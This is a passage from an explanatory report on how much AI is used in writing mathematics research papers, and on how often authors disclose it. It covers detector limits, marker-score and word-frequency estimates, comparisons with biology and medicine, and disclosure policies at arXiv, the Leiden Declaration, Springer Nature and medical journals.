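unslop itself suggests that the detector may be blind to mathematics. Once a program has removed the equations and references from a mathematics paper, the remaining prose is sparse and doesn't resemble the scientific English on which the detector was trained. A sentence like "Let *X* be a compact space and let *f* be as in Lemma 2.3" has almost no room for style. A person and an LLM would write it in the same words, so it carries no evidence either way. A detector needs enough sentences where the two would have written differently, and in a proof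 there may be very few. Pangram's chief executive told NPR that its detector, too, is more likely to make mistakes when there isn't much writing to evaluate.

Displayed formulas can also cause problems when a program extracts text from a PDF. Their symbols sit at various heights, and the program may return fragments of them in the middle of sentences. If the cleaning step misses some of these fragments, the detector gets strings that look like neither human nor AI prose.

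The table uses the correction formula applied earlier to Epoch AI's count to show how much the blind spot matters. Assuming a false positive rate of 0.4%, it gives the share of mathematics papers that would really be AI-written, both for the 0.7% that unslop measured and for 1.7%, the top of its 95% confidence interval.

| Share of AI-written mathematics papers that the detector catches | True share if 0.7% flagged | True share if 1.7% flagged |
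|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 18.8% | 81.3% |

The 85% detection rate is unslop's own figure for AI academic text in general. If it held for mathematics, the two flagged papers would mean that AI writing there is very rare, but they would be compatible with almost any amount of AI writing if the detector caught only one AI-written mathematics paper in fifty.

unslop describes the mathematics figure as a lower bound and says its data cannot separate low adoption from low sensitivity. It deserves some credit for that, because the study is also an advertisement. It ends with an invitation to try the detector, and a finding that AI writing is everywhere is a good reason to want one. unslop says it makes no money from the tool. In any case the incentive would be to report too much AI writing, so it can't explain a figure as low as 0.7%.

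### Marker scores and disclosure in the same papers

A third approach is to list markers of AI prose and count them. Goldsmith-Pinkham's examples include phrases such as "load-bearing" and "smoking gun", sentences of the form "it's not X, but Y", and bold type in odd places. A marker score is cruder than a neural network, but anyone can see why a paper got its score, and the designer can choose markers that make sense for mathematics.

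One online survey of arXiv mathematics applies such a score to papers from August 2025 to September 2026 and records what they disclose about AI use. It covers every preprint announced in 28 categories, provided a program could read the preprint's LaTeX source. The source is easier to analyze than a PDF because special symbols mark where formulas begin and end, so a program can separate them cleanly from the prose.

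Each paper gets a score from 0 to 21. A score of 5 or more counts as apparent AI writing, and 10 or more as apparent heavy AI writing. The cutoffs are the same in every category. A higher score is stronger evidence of AI use, but no score proves it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that human papers score 1.5 points on average, AI-drafted papers score 8, and both sets of scores follow a Poisson distribution. A threshold of 5 would catch 90% of the AI-drafted papers and wrongly include 1.9% of the human ones. A threshold of 10 would include almost no human papers but catch only 28% of the AI-drafted ones. The lower threshold is therefore more useful for estimating how common AI drafting is, and the higher one for finding papers that an AI almost certainly drafted.

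The lower threshold is also more sensitive to changes in human style. If mathematicians picked up a few habits from the chatbots they read and their average score rose from 1.5 to 2, the proportion of human papers scoring 5 or above would rise from 1.9% to 5.3%, which would look like growth in AI writing. The survey's first month, August 2025, can't serve as a human baseline because ChatGPT had been out for nearly three years by then. A baseline would require papers from before ChatGPT, like those in unslop's control group.

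The survey sorts disclosures of AI use into three nested categories. The broadest includes any paper that reports using an AI tool for any purpose, including code, computation, literature searches and language. The second includes only papers that state that a model wrote or helped write the text, and the third only those that state that a model generated the text. Enomoto's paper, whose closing note says that AI drafted or substantially revised almost all the prose, would belong in at least the first two. A paper that thanks Claude for the key lemma but says nothing about the writing belongs only in the first.

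The survey's broadest category is very close to what Epoch AI counted to get 4% for April and 25% for August, so the two series should roughly agree in the months they share. Some differences would not be surprising, because the survey leaves out a few arXiv mathematics categories, including General Mathematics and Statistics Theory, and papers without LaTeX source, which are more likely to come from people outside the profession. The survey's narrower categories are about writing, whereas Epoch AI's 6% is about contributions to the research, so those figures aren't comparable. The survey begins eight months before April 2026, so it is more useful for finding when the rise began.

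This design is more informative than a count of acknowledgments or a detector study alone because disclosed AI drafts can calibrate the score. Papers with a disclosed AI-generated draft are known cases, so the proportion of them scoring 5 or more estimates the score's sensitivity in mathematics, an estimate that unslop lacked.

This example again uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 papers in one month disclose an AI-generated draft, and 30 of those 40 score 5 or more, so the sensitivity is about 75%. Suppose also that 2% of papers from before ChatGPT reach that score, and that 150 of this month's 1,000 do. The correction formula then gives a true share of (0.15 − 0.02)/(0.75 − 0.02), or about 18%. That is about 178 papers with AI-drafted text, of which 40 disclose it, a disclosure rate of about 22%. Repeating the calculation for each month would show whether authors were becoming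 more open about using AI to draft their text.

The calculation rests on a weak assumption, that authors who disclose an AI draft write like those who don't disclose one. Someone hiding an AI draft will probably remove the bold type and the "smoking guns". Papers with undisclosed drafts would then score lower than the known cases, so the true sensitivity would be below 75%. That would mean more AI drafting than the calculation suggests, and a disclosure rate below 22%.

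Evidence from other fields suggests that such hiding, or at least silence, is common. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) highlights evidence that authors still conceal or play down their use of LLMs to generate text. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only one in 40 of those they suspected of AI writing disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026). Most of these papers are not mathematics, and some may have been wrongly suspected, but false positives would have to be extremely common for the true disclosure rate to be anywhere near 100 per cent.

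*GPT Editors, Not Authors* (2025) notes that published estimates of AI writing in research articles range from just over 1% to more than 20% in some groups, depending on the detection tool, the database and the field. A trend measured with one tool on one set of papers is much more reliable than a comparison between two tools, as long as neither the models' style nor the way people write without AI has changed too much over that period.

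### When a person writes up the proof

No detector, however good it gets, will find anything in a proof that an LLM proposed and a mathematician wrote up alone.

A large part of AI use in mathematics seems to be help with the mathematics itself. De Bie found acknowledged AI use in 61 papers, and in 53 of them AI had helped with the mathematics. The text of many of those 53 could have been written entirely without AI. This may be another reason why unslop's detector found so little, since mathematicians may have used AI a lot but rarely to write.

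How much of a trace AI leaves in the text depends on how the mathematician works. Rewriting an AI draft sentence by sentence keeps its order, emphasis and much of its phrasing, and Pangram's 37 out of 40 suggests that this is often enough to reveal the use of AI. Someone who works through the argument on a blackboard and then writes it from memory keeps only the mathematics. An odd choice of lemma or an unexpected technique from another field might make a specialist wonder where the idea came from, but mathematicians also make such choices without AI.

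A high score can also mislead, since unslop reports that its detector cannot tell a lightly edited document from a wholly generated one. A low rate of apparent AI writing is weak evidence that few mathematics papers involve AI. A high rate, measured with a detector tested on mathematics, would be good evidence of AI in the writing but would not show whether the theorems came from AI.

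## Acknowledged AI use in biology, physics, statistics and medicine

Mathematicians acknowledged AI more often in August 2026 than biologists or medical researchers did in the main counts from those fields. Most of these counts are hard to compare with the mathematics figure because the years, the kinds of paper and the questions put to authors differ. The fairest comparison is with biology, where 17% of preprints acknowledged LLM use, as Abrishami reported for Epoch AI on 30 October 2026. The figure for August's mathematics preprints was 25%.

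### Biology, physics and statistics

The 17% excludes specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Slightly more biology preprints acknowledge these tools than acknowledge LLMs, but mathematicians rarely use them, so biology might well be ahead of mathematics on a count of all AI. With 18% of biology preprints acknowledging a specialised tool, for example, the share acknowledging any AI could range from 18% (if every paper that credits an LLM also credits a specialised tool) to 35% (if no paper credits both). The overlap is probably large. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that the two kinds of AI complement each other, with scientists using LLMs for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions in their field.

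Authors also have more reason to mention specialised tools than LLMs. A biologist who predicts a protein's shape with AlphaFold has to say so in the methods section so that others can repeat the work, but they don't need to know whether ChatGPT tidied the discussion section. If LLMs still get almost as many acknowledgments as specialised tools, biologists probably use LLMs a good deal more.

The biology preprints come from bioRxiv, the field's counterpart to arXiv. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) lists eight principles for the server, none of which includes a request for a statement on AI use.

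Epoch AI's dataset *AI use in research*, updated on 9 November, also includes estimates of the share of physics and statistics papers that acknowledge LLM use. It uses the same measure for all four fields, so it is the best source for tracking how they compare.

Word frequencies give a rough baseline for AI writing in physics and statistics. The United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* lists estimates for September 2024 of 12.9% in statistics, 10.3% in biomedical science and 9.8% in physics. These match the estimates by Liang and colleagues, who put mathematics at 7.7%. (The university presents the figures as shares of abstracts, but Liang and colleagues estimated shares of sentences.) Because the method and month are the same for every field, the ranking is more meaningful than the levels. Mathematics had the least LLM writing of the four fields. Physics World's *Scientists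 are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) also reported an especially steep rise in AI writing in physics. Mathematics nonetheless has more acknowledgments of AI use than biology, so acknowledgments do not simply follow AI writing.

### Disclosures to medical journals

In 2023 the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, began requiring authors to say whether they had used AI to create or edit their manuscripts. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of the journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2,257 of them, or 2.7%. The monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2%.

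That was an early version of the study, presented at a conference. The later journal version gives a rise from 1.71% to 5.97%, and *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, the researchers' reply to a reader, gives "up to 6%". In both versions, growth was slower than in mathematics. A rise from 1.6% to 4.2% in 20 months means doubling about every 14 months, while the mathematics share doubled about every month and a half.

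Most of the declared use was for writing. In the conference version, language and editing made up 50.0% of the reasons authors gave, data analysis and statistics 11.8%, and drafting 8.2%. In the journal version, language editing made up 67.7% of reported uses. Some of the difference may come from how Llama 3.3, the LLM that sorted the answers for the conference version, drew the categories. If the 11.8% refers to manuscripts, authors declared AI help with data analysis in about 266 manuscripts, or roughly one in 300 submissions. Letters to the editor and opinion pieces were also more likely than original research to declare AI use, as one would expect if authors mainly wanted help with prose.

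*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals. In earlier surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers said they used AI. Disclosure was even less common in published articles on medical education. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a statement in 51 of 2,046 empirical papers (2.5%), and nearly half of those 51 were in a single journal.

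A compulsory question produces disclosure rates of only 4% or 6%, yet mathematicians volunteer the information in 25% of papers. One possible explanation is that medical authors disclose AI use to the editors who will decide whether to publish their paper, whereas mathematicians posting a preprint face no such decision. In the opinion paper *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, the Japanese obstetrician Matsubara (2026) argues that authors may fear a lower score for polished English if they admit that AI helped with it. They may also fear that editors will wonder why they didn't use AI if the English is clumsy.

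Matsubara's other explanation is that authors can't tell what they have to disclose. Many journals ask authors to disclose AI that "edits" a manuscript but not AI that checks grammar and spelling. When an author asks AI to improve the English in a paragraph, it does both.

### The estimate that 89% of biomedical papers show LLM vocabulary

The gap between AI use and disclosure in these fields may be much larger than the surveys suggest. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that 89% of biomedical papers published in December 2025 contained text that an LLM had written or edited. The study covered 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles run by the US National Institutes of Health.

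Their method is related to the mixture model that Liang and colleagues used, but it estimates the share of papers rather than sentences. They started with 379 words whose use had jumped after ChatGPT appeared, including ordinary ones like "these" and "potential". For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025 to predict *p*, the share of papers that would contain the word if LLMs did not exist. The observed share is *f*.

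Liang and colleagues estimated word frequencies in LLM text by generating some, but the result depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues instead assumed that every LLM-assisted paper contains the word, which gives the lowest possible estimate:

**share of LLM-assisted papers ≥ (f − p) / (1 − p)**

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts predicted not to contain the word shows that at least 25% of the abstracts involved an LLM.

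The true share is higher because many LLM-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". To get a better estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers containing at least one word from a large set. With enough words, almost every LLM-assisted paper contains at least one, so the assumption that 100% do is nearly correct and the lower limit becomes a fair estimate. If the set is too large, however, every human paper will contain one of the words too. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded any estimate with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the highest of the rest. Picking the highest could bias the result upward, but in simulated data with a known LLM share, the method was always within two points.

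For full papers, the estimate rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, ending at 89% in December.

A paper can count toward the 89% because of a single edited paragraph. When Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, the December estimate was 40% for passages from anywhere in the paper, 68% for those from discussion sections and 32% for those from methods sections. So nearly all papers showed some LLM vocabulary, but most of their text may have been free of it.

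The exact figure is less certain than its standard error of three points suggests. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*), so the estimate depends on the small share of papers that contain *none* of the words. Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words to compare countries, and the share of papers without any of them fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. If people's own word choices had not changed since 2022, about 71% of papers (1 − 5/17) would be LLM-assisted. If people had picked up some of the words from chatbots, so that only 10% of papers written without LLMs now lacked them all, the estimate would be 50% (1 − 5/10).

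Holzwarth and colleagues accept that extending the trend line gets riskier every year, though they expect human vocabulary to change more slowly than LLM use. They also note that some writers now avoid the telltale words, which lowers the estimate. They cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing. Most biomedical papers therefore likely involve some AI writing or editing now, even if the share is below 89%.

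Language explains much of it. The 2025 estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries, with the United Kingdom at 28% and South Korea at 85%. Disclosures to the JAMA Network fit this pattern, since authors from Taiwan declared AI use most often, in 7.2% of manuscripts.

### Which figures can be compared

| Source | Papers | Date | Share | What authors report |
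|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints | August 2026 | 25% | AI use, in the paper |
| Abrishami | Biology preprints | Published October 2026 | 17% | LLM use, in the paper |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | May 2025 | 4.2% | AI used to create or edit the manuscript, in answer to a required question |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | 2024 | 5.7% | AI use, disclosed to the journal |

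The first two rows are almost directly comparable. The 89% figure doesn't belong in the table because it estimates apparent AI writing rather than acknowledged use.

The medical counts are also old. In April 2026, 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, about the same share as in the JAMA Network journals eleven months earlier, so there is no sign that mathematicians were unusually open about AI before that spring. If the JAMA Network's disclosure rate kept doubling every 14 months, it would have reached about 9% by August 2026, roughly a third of the mathematics share. New data may not settle how the two fields compare, because the network changed its instructions on what to disclose that month, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

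A firmer comparison uses the disclosure rate, meaning the share of AI-assisted papers that disclose the assistance. If 52% of biomedical papers in 2024 had help from an LLM and authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of submissions to BMJ Group journals, the disclosure rate was about 11%. The surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite would put it between 8% and 20%. In mathematics it was at least 25% in August 2026, since it would be 25% even if every preprint that month involved AI. So mathematicians disclosed a larger share of their AI use than these medical authors did.

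Dividing 17% by 89% gives a disclosure rate of about 19% for biology. This estimate is less reliable because only 1.8% of the PubMed Central papers are preprints and the archive includes many medical papers.

### Why mathematicians report help with proofs

The kind of help authors report differs even more than the amount. De Bie found that 87% of the mathematics papers acknowledging AI reported help with the mathematics, while half to two thirds of the uses reported to the JAMA Network journals were language editing. Kayvan Kousha found that acknowledgments of LLMs in academic papers, not only medical ones, covered a fairly narrow set of tasks, as Library Learning Space (2025) reported.

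Some of the contrast comes from what authors are asked. The JAMA Network asked about AI used to create or edit the *manuscript*, and an author who answers that literally will talk about editing. A doctor who got the idea for a study from ChatGPT could honestly leave it out. Mathematicians writing an acknowledgment have no set question to answer, and many follow something like Etingof's advice to credit creative contributions, which doesn't cover polishing the English.

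Most of the medical manuscripts are also from 2024 or earlier, when an LLM could improve a paragraph but was rarely much help with a research-level proof. The AI use acknowledged in mathematics papers from the same period might have been mostly editing too.

But there is probably a real difference between the fields. In mathematics the proof is the result, and an LLM can write an entire proof. In a clinical trial, an LLM can suggest the hypothesis and write the analysis code, but people still have to recruit the patients. The LLM's suggestion is a small part of several years' work by a large team, who may not think to mention it. A lemma stays visible in the finished paper, and mathematicians were thanking colleagues for lemmas long before LLMs existed.

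Scientists in other fields do use AI for ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics in seven fields, including mathematics. Reading and writing took up more than half of the average scientist's messages, but scientists exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. All three authors work for OpenAI, and the scientists had signed up for its academic plan, so they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists. Still, openRxiv, which runs preprint servers and has no product to sell, also describes AI as common in the design and analysis of research.

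A count of biology preprints from August 2026, sorted by type of use as Epoch AI sorts the mathematics ones, would help separate these explanations. If biologists' acknowledgments were still mostly about editing, without a journal's form to influence them, the date and the wording of the question could not be the main reasons.

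## Rules and norms that ask authors to disclose AI use

Anyone who posted a mathematics preprint on arXiv in 2026 already had to report significant AI use. arXiv announced this requirement at the end of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Library Learning Space reported. In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for unchecked AI output. A group of mathematicians and other scholars published the Leiden Declaration in June, and the publisher Springer Nature revised its rules in September.

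| Rule or request | Start | Does it bind? | Who enforces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's AI policy | January 2023 | Yes, everyone who posts | Moderators and staff | Significant use of text-generating AI |
| Cambridge University Press policy | March 2023 | Yes, its authors | Editors and publisher | Any use of generative AI |
| arXiv's one-year ban | May 2026 | Yes, everyone who posts | Moderators and staff | AI output that the authors didn't check |
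| Leiden Declaration | June 2026 | No | Nobody | All automated tools, including proof assistants |
| Springer Nature's revised policies | September 2026 | Yes, its authors | Editors and publisher | AI uses, graded by risk |
| Springer's compulsory AI statement, as De Bie reports it | End of 2026 | Yes, new submissions | Editors and publisher | Details not yet known |

### arXiv's duty to report and its one-year ban

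Authors on arXiv have long had to report significant use of sophisticated tools such as instruments and software, and in 2023 arXiv added text-generating AI to the list. arXiv requires authors to report these tools because readers need to know about them to evaluate the work. Under the same policy, every author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, however the text was produced, and nobody may list an AI as an author.

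The policy leaves mathematicians a lot to interpret, because it doesn't define "significant" and tells authors to report AI use in line with their subject's standards for methodology. In biology that means a methods section, but mathematics papers rarely have one, and mathematicians have never had to explain whether they found a proof on paper or at a blackboard. An author who had GPT-5.6 Sol prove a lemma almost certainly has to report it, while one who had it correct the commas probably doesn't. An author who asked it for references could argue either way.

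arXiv also can't easily tell who has broken the rule. Its moderators are volunteers who don't referee papers, and a lemma from an LLM looks like any other lemma. In September 2026, 85 of the 152 papers that De Bie opened had no AI statement. One arXiv editor replied to De Bie's emails and promised to look further into whether papers include such statements, which suggests that arXiv wasn't routinely checking for them.

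In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for failing to check an LLM's output, not for failing to disclose its use. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not done this checking. The technology news site 404 Media quoted his examples, which were invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, an author's papers must be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can be submitted to arXiv.

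arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work from some of them, depending on the reason for the suspension. The requirement typically ends after three such papers. Sigurðsson called this enforcement of existing policy and not a new rule. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson said that such tools have a short useful life, because AI models change and users adapt.

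arXiv bans people for failing to check their papers, not for failing to disclose AI use. A mathematician who lets Claude write an entire paper, checks every line and never mentions Claude has broken the reporting rule but left no evidence that would trigger a ban, while one who discloses everything but overlooks a single invented citation could be banned for a year. The ban might still encourage disclosure a little, because arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, which gives them a reason to ask each other where a reference or a paragraph came from.

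### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out of a conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists attended. A working group of 16 worked on the text for the next eight months and published it on 2 June 2026.

The first recommendation to individual mathematicians is to "transparently disclose the use of automated tools", including LLMs, other machine learning systems, proof assistants and mathematical software. The disclosure should go in a section headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure". Referees should follow their publisher's guidelines and, where AI is allowed, be open about how they used it.

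Leiden's wording is broader than arXiv's policy because it omits the word "significant". Read literally, it covers a spelling correction by ChatGPT and a polynomial factored with a computer algebra system. The working group probably didn't intend to cover minor copyedits, and it expects the form of the section to evolve. But Leiden gives authors no more help than arXiv in deciding which uses are too minor to disclose.

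The Declaration consists of non-binding recommendations, and its working group has no power over journals or preprint servers. But it calls on professional organisations to take the lead on publishing policy, including disclosure, which could result in binding rules.

The Declaration's influence comes from its supporters. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide federation of national mathematical bodies, endorsed it, and Ulrike Tillmann, then the union's vice president, wrote that fair and transparent practices must guide the future of mathematical research. The union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, Gizmodo reported when the Declaration had a little over 130 signatories. It had more than 3,300 by the end of July, according to *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (Harris, 2026). Harris thinks it now represents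 something of a consensus among mathematicians, but he is a member of the working group and so not a neutral judge.

Two prominent mathematicians who had not signed, Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales, objected to a different passage, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Both think an AI can legitimately be the author of a result, and they gave the disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances as an example. OpenAI has similarly argued that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. These are not arguments against disclosure, since crediting an AI as an author requires disclosing that it did the work.

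### Publishers and conferences

Journals had disclosure rules well before 2026. Cambridge University Press, which publishes about 400 journals, announced in March 2023 that authors must declare any use of generative AI, according to Times Higher Education's *First AI ethics policy unveiled by Cambridge University Press* (2023). In late 2024, *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) described mandatory declaration as the consensus of academic publishing. Etingof told students in May 2026 that many journals require authors to acknowledge AI used for creative tasks.

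These rules apply to journal submissions, and a preprint is usually online before any editor sees the paper. They can still affect arXiv preprints, because most mathematicians post and submit nearly the same file. An author who knows that a journal asks for an AI statement may well write it before posting. But if the journal collects the information through a form or cover letter, the preprint doesn't need to include a statement.

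Springer Nature, a major publisher of mathematics, announced its revised AI policies on 10 September 2026 in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance to support responsible AI use*. The policies sort uses of AI by risk. Improving language and cleaning data are relatively low-risk, while suggesting methods, finding patterns in data and helping to interpret results require more human oversight and transparency. Authors may not use AI to generate conclusions.

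That scheme fits laboratory science better than mathematics. In a clinical paper, the conclusions are the authors' interpretation of their data. The closest equivalent in a mathematics paper is a theorem, and in Enomoto's paper a model proposed the central conjecture and other models proved much of what is known about it. A strict reading would require Springer Nature's journals to refuse such a paper, while a looser one would allow it if the authors had used their own judgment by checking the proofs and being able to explain them. Mathematical editors will presumably prefer the looser reading, but it is unclear from the announcement which one applies.

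De Bie, who serves on the editorial board of a Springer journal, adds that Springer has told the board that AI statements will be obligatory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. It isn't clear from De Bie's account whether this applies to every Springer journal. If authors who used no AI also have to say so, a paper without a statement would be incomplete, whereas under most existing rules it could mean either no AI or no disclosure. Both of these Springer changes came too late to affect the preprints that Epoch AI counted for April to August.

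A binding rule can also fail for lack of enforcement. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes the case of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference whose call for papers required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, served on the programme committee and judged at least 12 of his 42 assigned papers to be low-quality and heavily AI-generated. Six were obvious, and the other six were harder to spot. One of the harder six got good marks from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. In another case, the authors admitted that LLMs had written the entire paper, that they had never read it, and that they wanted to see whether it would get past the referees.

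Kretschmer thinks the disclosure rule looks sensible but is too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few of those who followed it in good faith gave enough detail to help a referee. This is one committee member's experience of one conference in a field close to mathematics, but first-hand accounts of enforcement are hard to find.

### What He and Bu found in 5,114 journals

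Two researchers at Peking University, He and Bu (2025), conducted the largest study of whether such rules work, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. In January 2025, they looked up the AI policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citations. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy the researchers could find, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure.

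He and Bu then estimated how much AI writing appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. They applied Liang and colleagues' mixture model to adjectives. AI writing grew from 2023 in journals with and without policies, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

The finding of equal growth in AI writing is solid enough, but it doesn't show that disclosure rules fail. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% also allowed AI for writing and editing, so their authors could use as much AI as they liked if they disclosed it. One would expect equal growth even if every author complied. A fair test would check whether authors disclosed their use.

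For that, He and Bu had the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI for writing. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when He and Bu put the ratio of AI writing to disclosure at about 40 to 1. (They estimated AI writing for whole groups of papers and never labelled individual ones, so nobody knows which of the silent papers had something to disclose.)

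About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in those journals. If papers were divided between journals with and without a policy in the same proportion as the journals themselves, authors under a policy were about 0.9 times as likely to disclose as authors without one. With only 76 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. A modest increase in disclosure is possible, but a tripling would almost certainly have shown up.

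Even that conclusion depends on which journals had a rule at the time, and He and Bu did not know when each policy began. If a journal adopted a policy in July 2024 and took nine months to publish a paper, the first papers submitted under the policy would appear in April 2025, yet the journal would count as having a policy throughout. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of them came from the comparison group, the 1,529 journals that had no policy in January. He and Bu acknowledge that recent policies may not yet have affected published papers.

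A more basic limit for mathematics is that the study did not test disclosure of mathematical help in any journal. He and Bu looked only for policies on AI-generated text, and when they searched papers for disclosures, they used an LLM to discard any that weren't about writing. An author who credited Claude with the key lemma would have been counted as not disclosing AI use. They also searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, whereas mathematicians often put the statement at the end of the introduction. They grouped mathematics with physics, computer science and engineering, so the study has no separate figure for mathematics.

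How a journal asks about AI use may matter more than whether it has a policy, because authors have to answer a question on a submission form but can easily overlook a paragraph on a website. The JAMA Network asks every author, and in May 2025 authors declared AI use in 4.2% of submissions, about ten times the share He and Bu found for the first quarter of that year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the JAMA Network counted declarations made at submission and He and Bu counted disclosures in published papers.

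A low disclosure rate can rise even when the rule stays the same. arXiv's reporting duty did not change between 2023 and 2026, yet *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reports that authors disclosed AI use in 3,575 (11%) of the 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026.

### Why authors keep quiet

He and Bu suspect that authors fear how editors, reviewers and colleagues will react if they admit using AI, since doing so might cast doubt on the work's originality and bring stricter scrutiny. That is plausible, but He and Bu did not ask any authors. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Bu's team hopes to add surveys.

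Mathematicians who disclose AI use have some reason to fear criticism, since some people have openly deplored colleagues who post papers described as AI-generated and human-verified. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) endorses the Leiden Declaration's clause on disclosure and warns strongly against a scenario in which authors use AI covertly to escape their peers' criticism. Harsher criticism of papers that disclose AI use could therefore give other authors more reason to hide theirs.

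Other authors don't disclose AI use because they used it only to edit their English, and De Bie accepts that they often have no duty to report this. It is also unclear which tools count as AI. One reader of Times Higher Education's article on He and Bu's study commented that they had used voice recognition software for years because of a disability. They would resent it being grouped with ChatGPT, but couldn't see how a rule would avoid that.

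Glynn is unsympathetic to both reasons. He and Bu had described authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach", but he told Bradford that he would call it a lie, comparable to hiding a conflict of interest. He wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing ends. His criticism of the exemptions is convincing. The word "lie" fits someone who hides an AI-written proof from a journal that asked about AI use, but it is harsh for an author who had a chatbot correct uses of "a" and "the" and thought the rules didn't cover that.

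Kretschmer was surprised that so many fellow researchers opposed disclosure, and he thinks most of the arguments he has heard for keeping things as they were leave out important facts about the present situation.

### Why authors disclose

Etingof assures students that they get full credit for a paper's results even if AI helped with some of the proofs. On that view, disclosing AI use doesn't reduce an author's credit. Gowers and Hales would presumably not give full credit when an AI has done all the work, and a hiring committee might not either, so the assurance is more convincing when AI helped with a lemma than when it produced the entire proof.

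Authors also owe credit to people whose ideas appear in AI output. Etingof warns that an LLM may reproduce someone's idea without citing it, and that an author who pastes in the text could plagiarize unknowingly. The Leiden Declaration therefore recommends that authors actively try to find the sources behind AI output and say in the paper if they can't find them. Disclosing which arguments came from a model also shows readers where uncredited sources are most likely to turn up.

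Under both arXiv's policy and the Leiden Declaration, human authors are responsible for errors whether or not they disclose AI use, but disclosure helps the people who check the paper. Tao points out that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and that readers can use these to decide where to slow down. AI-polished proofs can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A referee who knows which steps came from a model can at least start with those, which might have helped catch the hollow proofs in the SODA paper.

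De Bie's main argument is that an AI statement is a kind of methodology section and should specify the models, the sections or lemmas they helped with, and whether authors used them for exploration, proof or review. De Bie also wants authors to disclose any funding from AI companies or early access to their models. arXiv's wording on AI doesn't cover either.

Such a record would be useful beyond the paper itself. Tao complains that most public evidence about what AI can do in mathematics has a reporting bias, because people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. If an author writes that a model proved Lemma 4 on the ninth attempt, after a co-author had suggested the right induction, other mathematicians learn far more about the model than they would from "We used AI tools in preparing this paper." The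 vaguer statement might well satisfy arXiv, though, and would count toward Epoch AI's 25%.

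## Why the share rose: more use, more disclosure or different papers

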